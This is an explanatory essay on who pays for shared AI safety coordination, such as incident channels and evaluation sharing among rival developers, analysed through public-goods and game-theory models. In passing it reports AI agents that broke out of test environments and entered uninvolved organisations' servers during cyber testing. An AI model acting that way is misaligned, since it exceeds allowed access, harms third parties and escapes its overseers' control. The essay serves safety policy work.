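# Who pays for shared coordination work in AI safety: funding evaluation sharing and incident channels among competing developers

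## What coordination work in AI safety consists of and who does it

Companies that develop advanced AI models learn about the models' dangers by testing them and watching what goes wrong in use. Much of what one company learns would help the others, and some of it would help governments and the public. Sharing this information takes coordination work, which consists of receiving the information, checking it, removing details that identify people or firms, passing it on, bringing the recipients together, and maintaining the definitions and formats they all rely on. A coordinating body is an organisation that does this work, and it can be industry-run, non-profit or public. A shared safety network is a group of developers, evaluators or public institutes that exchange safety information under common rules.

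A developer might test how well a new AI agent (a model with the tools to act on computer systems on its own) can break into computers. The test is supposed to run in a sealed environment, but an engineer reading the logs finds that the agent reached the open internet and entered a server belonging to an uninvolved company. Five rival developers run similar tests, and any of them may have the same security flaw.

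Something close to this happened in 2026. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July prompted its rival Anthropic to search its own records. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI models hack multiple organizations during research testing*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Two of those organisations had noticed nothing.

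That news spread by public announcement, without a coordinating body. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are seldom announced. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near-miss reports to be the most valuable, because "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published". An incident channel is an arrangement for organisations to report failures, near misses, threats or vulnerabilities to others who can learn from them.

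### One report, step by step

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a detailed public plan for such a channel. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation opened it for comment on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments in early September, so SAFE's rules indicate what the work would involve but not yet how well it goes.

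At intake, somebody has to decide whether the event belongs in the channel. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft under which members would report any case in which an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report certain near misses. A belief that the environment was simulated would not remove the duty to report. The developer in the example would send a first confidential report within four business days and keep the prompts, the trace of the agent's steps, its tool calls and the credentials it held. The coordinating body therefore needs someone on duty who can understand such a report and a secure system to store it, since a password in the logs may still give access to the third party's server.

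The developer's lawyers get involved at the same time. SAFE offers no safe harbour (legal protection for a company that volunteers damaging facts about itself), so they will want to review the wording. They must also work out whether the developer owes a government a separate report, which can be unclear. LawAI, a legal research organisation, found it unclear whether existing state laws covered an incident with limited monetary harm and no physical injury. In the Hugging Face case, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the event fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI did notify the authorities in the EU.

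Checking comes next, and the five rivals depend on it most, because two escapes that look alike can need different repairs. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Gold's *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models did not try to break out, and that the company said they had internet access because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. A rival that hears only "agent reached the internet" might spend a month hardening its sandbox when it should have contacted its contractor. To tell the two apart, analysts have to reconstruct the event from the logs. The SAFE draft has them review the model, its safeguards, the monitoring, the human operators and outside suppliers. This work requires people who understand both computer forensics and the behaviour of AI agents.

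Someone then has to remove identifying detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, already runs an exchange among its members. The Forum deals mostly in technical material, but its *Privacy Notice* states that shared items may contain online identifiers, users' prompts, model outputs and timestamps. Where European data protection law applies, the Forum needs a legal basis for handling them. The company is harder to hide than the user, because if only six firms run tests of this kind, a date or a turn of phrase in the model's output may be enough to identify the firm. A report on an unreleased model also reveals to rivals that the model exists, which is competitively sensitive information, and exchanging such information can reduce competition. Removing too much detail also does harm. If the fault lay with a contractor that sets up tests for two of the five rivals,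 and the contractor's name is removed, those two will not know that they share the problem.

Circulation means getting the alert to the person at each rival who runs the tests. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), the Frontier Model Forum helped to notify researchers doing similar work at other firms, according to its March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members now exchange information under that agreement. The Forum had spent about a year working with their experts and lawyers on the scope of the exchange and the legal protections it needed. The owner of the server that the agent entered must also be told. The SAFE draft would require members to tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, gives 72 hours as the limit for telling customers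 about a credible exposure of data.

Follow-up is the easiest step to leave out of a budget. Under the SAFE timetable, the developer that had the incident would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate and give an update on its repairs within 90. Someone would also have to ask the five other developers whether they have changed their own tests. The exchange would look for failures that recur across reports and might issue reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. GovAI recommends that the law require plans to fix failures, checks that developers have carried them out, and arrangements for sharing the lessons across the industry.

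### An evaluation result that several developers could use

Evaluation sharing, the passing of tests, test results or testing methods between organisations, requires much the same work. For example, one developer might write a set of prompts that reliably draws dangerous biological advice out of models with ordinary safeguards, and other developers might want to run it. Before they can, somebody has to repeat the result on a second model, put the prompts into a format that every firm's systems accept, and decide who may see them, since the set is itself a guide to misuse. The Frontier Model Forum has done work of this kind. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions evaluation datasets for cyber and biological risks that grew out of exchange among its members, and plans for sharing other resources that are too sensitive to publish.

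Two rivals can also test each other's models without an intermediary. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in August 2025 and published the results, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models comparable to its own but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI tested the Claude models on jailbreaks, made-up answers and conflicting instructions. The exchange went ahead even though Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month over a possible breach of its terms of use. The case is encouraging, but six developers working in pairs would need fifteen contracts, each with its own negotiation over access, whereas a common body would need only six agreements.

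### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Economists call a product of this kind a public good if one party can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can keep non-payers from using it. They call it a club good if it can be shared in the same way but members can exclude non-members.

A published definition of "incident" is a public good, because a seventh developer can adopt it free of charge and take nothing from the other six. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a similar starting point on 28 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports his suggestion that interested countries first agree on common incident categories and then work out secure exchange. Tests and detection rules that SAFE published would also be public goods. A members-only alert is a club good, and the Forum's exchange began as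 one, since the 2025 announcement restricted sharing to member firms.

A confidential SAFE report is a club good on the fourth day and may become a public good by the thirtieth. Excluding non-payers from this information can harm others, unlike excluding them from a tennis club, because the excluded developer keeps using the faulty test and its agent could enter anyone's server next. This may be part of why the Forum intends to try sharing with companies outside its membership. The labour behind the alert is neither a club good nor a public good, because an analyst who spends a week on one escape cannot spend it on another. Sending the finished finding to one more reader costs almost nothing, so nearly all the expense is in producing it.

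Free riding is benefiting from shared work while leaving others to fund it or do it. A developer can free ride financially by using the common definitions without contributing to their upkeep. It can also free ride on information by reading every alert but reporting none of its own near misses, each of which would take staff time to report and create some legal exposure. The operators of a members-only channel can exclude a firm that does not pay the fee. It is much harder for them to stop a paying member from withholding reports, because nobody else knows what that member has seen.

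### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often call everything described so far "incident reporting." *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a Frontier Model Forum issue brief dated 12 May 2026, separates three activities. This matters for funding because each activity has a different natural payer. The last row of the table applies the distinction to the escaped agent.

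| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Ongoing | After the event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many ways, among the participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
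| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |
| The escaped agent | Warning the five rivals | Notifying a regulator | Stopping the agent, closing the hole |

The developer whose agent has escaped usually pays for incident response, because it wants the agent stopped and has its own security staff and lawyers to do it. Reporting takes staff time at the company and requires the government to fund an office that can interpret the reports. The brief warns that a government with a mechanism for receiving reports may still lack the capacity to act on them. Information sharing has no obvious payer. The firm that sends a warning gains little from it directly, and each of the five firms that receive it would be content to let another pay.

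The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI disagree about whether companies should have to report near misses. The Forum would leave near misses mainly to voluntary sharing, because it thinks broad compulsory rules would bury serious reports under trivial ones and make companies wary of speaking freely. GovAI would make reporting them compulsory. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the developers' own announcements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. This is good evidence that the laws miss incidents, but it is little help in judging the Forum's concern that a wider duty would stop companies from sharing voluntarily. The duty would fall on the Forum's own members. If reporting were compulsory, a public office would need analysts to do much of the intake and checking; if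 it were voluntary, a body supported by companies would need them.

SAFE only partly fits the scheme. As in incident reporting, a specific event would trigger a report, and deadlines would apply. But the report would go to a private exchange, with government agencies present only as observers, and the lessons would be shared with everyone.

### The bodies that do the work

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association, founded in 2023, whose member companies fund it through fees and fill its operating board. The members taking part in its exchange are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has advertised for a Director of Programs to oversee regular expert workshops and a range of technical publications, and for an AI Biosecurity Manager to work towards consensus on threat models, thresholds and evaluations.

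Non-profit evaluators, the best known of which is METR in California, test models for dangerous abilities and develop methods that others can reuse. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, are public, searchable collections of cases of harm from AI systems. The cases come largely from press reports, so the databases contain little of what companies keep private.

National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine) against real people and organisations. Governments launched an international network in 2024 that links these institutes so they can compare and align their testing methods.

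More bodies may form. The alliance behind SAFE includes over 120 organisations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Each new body that handles confidential material will need its own secure system, lawyers and staff to read submissions. Unless the bodies agree on common formats, a developer whose agent escapes could have to write the same report several times.

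It is hard to tell from outside how much of this work goes undone for lack of money. Is it underfunded relative to its value to the companies and to everyone else? Who could pay for it, and how? Can competing companies fund it jointly without breaking competition law or giving the largest funder power over the findings?

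## Why members of a network pay too little for shared work

Organisations can agree that shared work is worth far more than it costs and still fail to pay for it, because each weighs its full payment against only its own share of the benefit. Economists have built on this point a theory of how much a group should spend on a public good and how much its members will spend if left to themselves.

In 1954, Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a group should buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes him as usually credited with bringing the theory into modern economics. Someone buying bread compares the price of another loaf with what it is worth to them, because nobody else eats it. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to all of them. The group should keep buying until that sum has fallen to the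 cost of one more unit. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom 1993) calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that the taxes paying for the good do not distort other decisions.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) addresses the second question. A member acting alone stops buying when its own benefit from one more unit equals the cost, even though the group's combined benefit from that unit is still well above the cost. The other members do not make up the difference, because they benefit from whatever one member buys. Once the member that wants the most has bought enough for itself, the rest have no reason to add anything. Olson thought that large groups would usually provide nothing without compulsion or a separate reward for contributing, while small groups, such as a network of six developers, would provide something but too little.

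### An example with six members

The numbers in this example are invented. They illustrate the argument and do not estimate the budget of any real body.

Suppose a coordinating body has a budget of g million dollars a year, and each of its six members gains 5·ln(1+g) million dollars a year from its work, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra million in the budget then adds less to a member's gain than the one before. The first adds about 3.5 million, the fourth about 1.1 million and the fifth about 0.9 million, so a member spending its own money would pay for the fourth million but not the fifth. More exactly, a member's marginal benefit is 5/(1+g), which equals the marginal cost of 1 when g = 4. Voluntary payments therefore total 4 million dollars a year, however the members divide them.

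The fifth million would have been worth 0.9 million to each of the six members, or more than 5 million to the group. Their combined marginal benefit is 30/(1+g), which falls to 1 at g = 29, so the best budget is 29 million, more than seven times what the members pay. With twelve such members, the voluntary budget would still be 4 million but the best one would be 59 million, which is why Olson expected larger groups to fall further short.

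An agreement to split the 29 million equally would cost each member 4.8 million and leave it 12.2 million better off after costs, compared with 7.4 million if they split the voluntary 4 million equally. But a member would do best by signing the agreement and then not paying. The budget would fall to 24.2 million, and the defaulter would lose 0.9 million in benefit but save 4.8 million.

If one member instead gains 12·ln(1+g), perhaps because it runs many more agents than the others, it will keep paying until g = 11. Another million would then bring each of the other five only about 0.4 million, so they pay nothing. The best budget for the group as a whole rises to 36 million.

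| Millions of dollars a year | Budget | Total gain to the six | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal members, voluntary payments | 4 | 48.3 | 44.3 |
| Equal members, best budget | 29 | 102.0 | 73.0 |
| One large member, voluntary payments | 11 | 91.9 | 80.9 |
| One large member, best budget | 36 | 133.6 | 97.6 |

The unequal group reaches 31% of its best budget, compared with 14% for the equal group. But the large member pays the entire bill and gets about a third of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by the word. He thought it might help explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of the United Nations and NATO, and why people complain that such organisations never have enough money.

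Whether the work begins can also depend on having a large member. Olson observed that the first unit of a collective good tends to be the most expensive, often because somebody has to set up an organisation. If the network needed another 5 million for lawyers and a secure system before it could take its first report, an ordinary member acting alone would have to spend 9 million to gain 8 million, while the large member would spend 16 million and gain almost 30 million.

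Olson's condition for reaching the best budget voluntarily is that members share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to what they gain from it. The large member would then pay 11.7 million of the 36 million, which is 0.7 million more than it was paying alone, and the others would pay 4.9 million each. The large member would end up 12.8 million better off. Each small member would be only 0.8 million better off than when it paid nothing, so it has little reason to hurry the negotiations. The large member also cannot easily threaten to cut its own payment, because it would suffer most from the cut.

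Someone would also have to find out what the work is worth to each member, and members have a reason to understate this if it determines their fees. In the version with equal members, a developer that claimed half its true gain would cut its fee from 4.8 to 2.4 million and lose only 0.4 million in benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bidding scheme, the Groves-Clarke mechanism, that removes the reason to lie but requires large side payments. The encyclopedia also reports an objection from the economist Leif Johansen, who saw little evidence that people systematically misstate their preferences in elections. Even an honest developer might get the figure wrong, because the value of a warning depends on an accident that has not happened.

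### Who pays for enforcement and for the office

A rule that everybody must pay, with a penalty for those who do not, moves the free-rider problem to the work of making and enforcing the rule. Ostrom (1990) explains why in *Governing the commons*, a study of how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. Somebody must work out the rules, and everyone benefits from good rules whether or not they helped to write them. Somebody must then check that members comply and be prepared to punish those who do not. Ostrom quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who pointed out that the burden of punishing falls on the punisher while the benefits spread across the whole group, which makes punishment a public good as well. Rewarding the punishers would create a third problem of the same kind. Economists call this nesting the second-order free-rider problem.

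In the example with equal members, a developer that withholds its 4.8 million costs each of the other five about 0.9 million, or 4.4 million in all. If recovering the money took 1.5 million in legal fees and staff time, the five would gain by pursuing it together, but none would gain by pursuing it alone. If it took half a million, any one of them would gain by acting alone. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment. Participants could put effort into building a scheme of sanctions, and they kept that effort high when it cost little relative to the benefits of the public good.

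A network can also include the cost of enforcement in its membership fee from the start. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, distinguish peer punishment, in which players fine free riders at their own expense, from pool punishment, in which players pay into a common fund for punishing them. A membership fee that covers an annual audit is a kind of pool. Nobody then has to volunteer to act against each member who breaks the rules, although the members must still agree to set up the pool.

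Ostrom explains that the entrepreneur who runs a company keeps the profit left after paying everyone else, and the ruler of a state keeps the surplus from taxes, so each has a reason to pay for monitoring. A non-profit coordinating body has no one in that position. If its audit prevents an accident at a member company, the benefits go to that company and to the people the accident would have harmed, but the body still has to find the money for its next audit.

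A similar difficulty affects ordinary running costs. Provan and Kenis (2008) distinguished networks that the members run together, networks that one lead member runs, and networks that a separate administrative organisation runs. People in charitable partnerships often call such an organisation a "backbone". Its work includes running the secure server, keeping an analyst on duty and updating the list of contacts. Every project in the network uses these services, but no single project is responsible for them.

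Suppose that three funders each want one project from the same organisation. Each project needs a million dollars for its own staff and materials, and all three depend on an office that costs 1.5 million a year. The office would cost the same without any one of the projects, so each funder offers only a million. The organisation now has 3 million for work that costs 4.5 million. A funder that pays for a new set of tests also has a finished product to point to, whereas a funder that pays for the office has to do so every year and gets nothing new to show for it. The office is therefore a public good for the funders. This argument is based on incentives, and only the accounts of real organisations can show how large the funding gap is.

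### The coordination gap in AI safety

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies the public-good argument to advanced AI. In frontier AI safety policies, developers set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would do together if prevention failed. These groups might first discuss a joint response during a crisis.

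The paper traces this neglect to the difference between private and social returns. A developer gains market share by moving fast, while the benefits of preparedness spread across society and its costs fall on whoever slows development, limits deployment or pays for standby capacity. Developers also have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger for action restricts managers' discretion and weakens the company's bargaining position with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate tipping points, in which cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the dangerous threshold was.

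Early-warning indicators also need steady funding, careful data collection and specialist analysts. Without these, Mengesha writes, monitoring decays into "periodic check-ins" that warn nobody in time, which makes its funding still harder to defend.

As a remedy, the paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. Developers and the other parties would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. A good plan might qualify a developer for lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or government contracts.

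The claim that members underinvest is plausible, but it rests on theory and on comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. Mengesha gives no figures for what anyone spends or ought to spend on preparedness, so the paper cannot show how large the shortfall is. The argument also covers costs of very different sizes. Holding back a product could cost a developer a great deal of revenue, while its share of the cost of an alert desk would be modest. Free riding is possible in both cases, but one member's own benefit is more likely to cover a smaller bill.

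Secrecy is a separate problem that more money would not solve. A developer could pay its full share of the registry's costs and still file a plan too vague to be useful. The rewards for good plans are meant to address this, but they would not fund the authority that reads the plans. Mengesha does not say who would, so the second-order problem remains.

Some of the paper's own comparisons also count against the strongest version of its argument. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a common scale for classifying nuclear incidents, and the International Health Regulations require states to report certain health threats within set times. Both arrangements exist despite having the features of a public good, so the theory also has to explain why somebody does pay in some cases.

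### When members do pay

One explanation is that one beneficiary is so large that it will pay alone, like the big developer in the example. But a network that relies on such a member is fragile. If the big developer left, the other five would start to pay, but the budget would fall from 11 million to the 4 million they would contribute in total.

A network can also withhold the benefit from anyone who does not pay. If the coordinating body could cut off non-payers completely, each of the six equal members would choose between paying 4.8 million for a gain of 17 million and getting nothing, so all six would pay. This works for a club good such as a members-only alert, but not for published definitions or tests.

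Members that expect to deal with one another for years have more reason to cooperate than those that meet once. Suppose that the six equal members share the 29 million and that, if anyone defaults, they all return to the voluntary budget of 4 million. A defaulter gains 4 million in the first year and then loses 4.8 million in every later year. A member therefore gains from defaulting only if it cares little about the future or expects to leave. The others must also be able to see the default, which is easy when a member misses a fee and hard when it fails to report a near miss. Even then, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Ostrom cites work by Kreps and colleagues showing that some uncertainty about payoffs can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but that the same game has many other stable outcomes.

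Finally, contributing may bring a private gain. Olson argued that large organisations that cannot compel membership must offer members something that non-members cannot have. A developer might join a network for a board seat, staff training or an early look at a new test, and its payment would also support the shared work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of British lighthouses, whose light any passing ship could use. Ports funded the lights by charging shipowners dues based on their ships' tonnage.

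This arrangement is vulnerable to competitors that don't provide the shared service. In the encyclopedia's example, a shopping centre recovers the cost of free parking through its shops, until a rival opens next door without a car park and charges less. A coordinating body that sold training to pay for its incident channel could likewise lose customers to a firm that sold only training.

All these calculations treat the members as indifferent to one another's success, which commercial rivals are not.

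### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested the theory many times with games played for real money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical version, in which ten students receive €10 each and secretly decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten. If everybody puts in everything, each student leaves with €20. But a student who contributes a euro gets back only 20 cents of it, so each does better by keeping the money, whatever the others do. A student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. If all ten reason this way, each leaves with €10.

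Real players contribute more than that, typically between 40% and 60% of the total that would be best for the group. Individual contributions range from nothing to everything a player has. When the same group plays repeatedly, contributions decline but do not fall to zero. Talking face to face raises them. In some experiments, larger groups contributed more, contrary to what economists expected.

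The decline may come partly from players learning that they earn more by giving less, and partly from the mix of players in the group. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) distinguishes "rational egoists" from "conditional cooperators", who will contribute if others do, and from "willing punishers". If conditional cooperators see others giving little, they cut their own contributions, so the total can fall even though most players began willing to cooperate. Knowledge of how others have behaved in the past is important in Ostrom's model, and a coordinating body could supply some of it by telling members who had paid and how much.

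The experiments give good reason to doubt that self-interest alone determines what people contribute, but the 40–60% range is weak evidence of how much a developer would pay into a safety network. The players are mostly students spending small sums that the experimenter has just given them, while a developer's contribution needs approval from a finance department and perhaps a board. On the other hand, a handful of developers know who the others are and can talk, which the students in the basic game cannot do.

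In some experiments, the group gets the public good only if contributions reach a set minimum. Raising the minimum led players to contribute more but made the group less likely to reach it. Networks that ask members to pledge money on condition that enough others do the same may face the same risk.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people respond to what others give. In a public radio fundraising campaign, callers who heard that another donor had given a large amount pledged more and were more likely to give again the following year.

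Government funding provides another test of the theory. In the example with equal members, if a government gave 2 million, the six would cut their own payments from 4 million to 2 million, leaving the total unchanged. *On the private provision of public goods*, a theoretical paper, analyses how far public money displaces private contributions in this way. Studies of American public radio found that private donors gave only 12 to 19 cents less for each dollar of government money, much less displacement than the example implies. Many donors probably value the act of giving as well as the broadcasts. A company that contributes only to receive alerts would have a stronger reason to cut its payment when public money arrived.

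## When competing developers gain or lose by sharing and paying

Free riding explains why a developer might not spend a week writing up an incident for the benefit of others. Rivalry can give it a reason to stay silent even if the write-up would take no time. Customers may hear of the incident and leave, the details may show a competitor how the developer builds its agents, and a competitor that avoids the same mistake can spend the weeks it saves on its next product.

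### An example with two rivals

Suppose two developers have each had an incident the other could learn from. The figures here are invented. A report costs the reporter $1 million in staff and legal time and another $2 million in lost advantage, which may mean customers, reputation or a technical lead. The report is worth $4 million to the rival, which avoids a similar accident.

| Gain to the first developer / gain to the second | Second reports | Second stays silent |
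|---|---|---|
| First reports | +1 / +1 | −3 / +4 |
| First stays silent | +4 / −3 | 0 / 0 |

Each developer does better by 3 if it stays silent, whatever the other does. So neither reports and both get nothing, although each would gain 1 if both reported. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma would remain without the lost advantage, but a lone reporter would lose 1 instead of 3, and two reporters would gain 3 each instead of 1. If the lost advantage exceeded 3, even a perfectly enforced agreement to report would leave both developers worse off, so they would have no reason to sign it, however much the public stood to gain.

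Rivalry also lowers what developers will pay. The six equal members in the earlier example paid 4 million in all. If each member loses 10 cents of business for every dollar a rival gains from the shared work, the voluntary budget falls to 1.5 million, because the five rivals together gain five times as much as the member does and its losses cancel half its own benefit. At 20 cents, the losses cancel the whole benefit and nobody pays. If each member instead gained 10 cents for every dollar a rival gains, because a rival's accidents hurt it too, the budget would rise to 6.5 million.

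### Sharing as a substitute for a firm's own spending

Economists first studied these incentives in computer security. From 1998 the American government encouraged companies to form information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), where firms in the same sector exchange security information. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) asked whether members would have any reason to share once they had joined. They acknowledged that a firm might withhold help because it could profit from a rival's breach. They deliberately left this rivalry out of their model by assuming that a firm's loss from a breach does not depend on what happens to the other firm. Any reluctance to share in the model must therefore have another cause.

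Two firms each choose how much to spend on security, x, to minimise P·L + x, where L is the loss from a breach and P is its probability. P falls as the firm spends more and as it receives more from its partner. The amount it receives is the partner's spending multiplied by θ, the fraction of its security information that the partner shares. A firm keeps spending until another dollar would cut its expected loss by only a dollar.

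Suppose the ISAC can dictate θ, the fraction of what it learns that each firm must share. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. If two firms would each spend $9 million alone but must share half of what they learn, each will spend $6 million, because $6 million plus half of the partner's $6 million gives the same protection as $9 million did. Breaches are as likely as before, and each firm saves $3 million.

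The general version assumes only that help from a partner does not make a firm's own spending more productive. Each firm then spends no more than it did without sharing, and its total expected cost falls, but security can improve or worsen. In one numerical example, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the probability of a breach rises from about 0.00185 to 0.00194. The firm still gains because it saves more than the extra risk costs it, but this calculation counts only the firm's own loss. If the accident is an agent entering an outsider's server, a network that lets its members cut their testing budgets could benefit every member and leave outsiders slightly less safe.

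In the paper's model, neither firm shares anything if the firms choose θ themselves. When one firm shares more, its partner can spend less and then has less to send back, so the first firm's own costs rise. (The formal proposition prints the inequality backwards, but the proof ends with the right conclusion in words.) A firm whose partner sends nothing back is indifferent to sharing, so even a tiny cost of writing a report would stop it from sharing. Two firms can therefore end up sharing nothing even if neither wishes the other harm.

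Gordon and colleagues consider a remedy that charges each firm for its partner's actual losses and credits it with the losses the partner would expect if both firms behaved ideally. In the example with two rivals, a developer that had to pay the 4 million its silence cost the other would be 1 million better off reporting. But the ISAC would have to verify every loss and know each member's chances of a breach well enough to set the credit, and nobody has the records to do that for AI agents.

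The paper offers little evidence on how ISAC members behaved. It cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Many of those companies may not have belonged to an ISAC.

### Sharing as a way to soften competition

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add competition by modeling two firms that sell similar products. Each firm decides how much to invest in security and what fraction of its security information to share, and then both set their prices.

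A firm attracts customers by investing in security and loses some when its rival invests. It also attracts customers when its rival shares information with it, because they expect the information to improve its defences. But a firm that shares information risks leaks about its own breaches. The paper cites a 2003 case in which the security firm NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing NGSS's vulnerability reports to third parties, and cut ties with it.

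In this model, a firm that shares bears the risk of a leak while its rival gets the customers, but it can still gain through higher prices. The rival raises its price as demand for its product grows, so the firm can raise its own without losing as many buyers. When a firm shares little, this gain outweighs the risk of leaks. As it shares more, the risk grows faster than the gain, so both firms settle on sharing some information but not all of it. This result follows partly from the assumption that the risk of leaks is small when a firm starts sharing and large when it shares nearly everything.

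Several conclusions are the opposite of those in the 2003 model. When one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by sharing and investing more, provided that security spending does not draw too many customers away from the rival. Firms selling close substitutes share the most, because they gain the most from weaker price competition. Larger firms share more than smaller ones, because they benefit from better security on more sales.

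Even so, the firms share less than would maximise their combined profits, because neither counts the benefit to the other. Even that level would be below the best level for society, because it ignores the benefit to customers. Some of the firms' extra profit also comes from customers paying higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose warn that a network could reduce social welfare if it also helped its members to fix prices, which competition law exists to prevent.

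Extensions of the model make the case for sharing more conditional. If cooperation between the firms made customers more nervous instead of less, neither firm would share anything. Sharing also becomes less attractive when it lowers the rival's unit costs, because the rival can then cut its prices. A preliminary analysis suggests that a firm that is better than its rival at using shared information may have less reason to share and more reason to free ride.

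For AI developers, the point about unit costs separates two kinds of safety information. Software that checks every user query for signs of misuse costs more to run as sales grow, so giving a rival a cheaper version would help the rival undercut the developer that shared it. Repairing a faulty test environment is a one-off cost, so sharing the method would affect a rival's prices much less. The model implies that developers will share the repair more readily than the software. It leaves out the contest to release the best product first, in which any time a rival saves is a loss to the developer that helped.

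In the model, both firms also share more and earn higher profits if one commits to sharing before the other decides. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents after OpenAI had done so, which fits the model's assumption that a firm loses less from news of its own breaches when its rival's breaches are also known. However, one case cannot show why Anthropic disclosed them.

### How much one developer's accident would hurt the others

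A developer can gain from reporting, whatever its rival does, if an accident at the rival would also hurt the developer. Suppose an accident at either developer would turn regulators and customers against both, and a report reduces the reporter's expected loss from this by 3.5 million. Reporting then brings the reporter −3 + 3.5 = +0.5 million. This can hold even if an accident is unlikely, because a warning that reduces the chance of a 350 million loss by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 3.5 million.

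Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that "the carelessness of one AI developer could devastate the entire industry" and at worst start a new "AI winter" in which the industry shrinks or collapses. He recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.

Trout concedes that no such accident had happened, so he argues from other industries, chiefly nuclear power. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 badly damaged the industry's profits in the United States and Japan, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Together with Chernobyl, they strengthened anti-nuclear movements as far away as Germany and Switzerland. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners saw that they were "hostages of each other" and created the Institute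 of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure to improve them. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum may be the start of something similar but has a very long way to go.

The comparison probably overstates how readily AI developers would help one another. American electric utilities in 1979 mostly served their own territories, so a plant owner could not expect to win customers from a disgraced neighbour, as an AI developer could. Any business that the reporter would gain from the rival's misfortune must therefore already be subtracted from the 3.5 million in the example. For an ordinary failure, such as a model that writes unreliable code, the result may well be negative. Trout observes that customers can compare everyday reliability through public tests and reviews, although businesses find the wider risks harder to judge. If an accident killed people,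 the reaction of governments could easily outweigh any gain in customers.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, and the case began to expose bad practice at both companies. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed for a settlement to prevent further reputational damage, and the parties abruptly settled. Companies that fear for their industry's reputation might therefore pay for a confidential channel among themselves but resist publishing what they learn from it.

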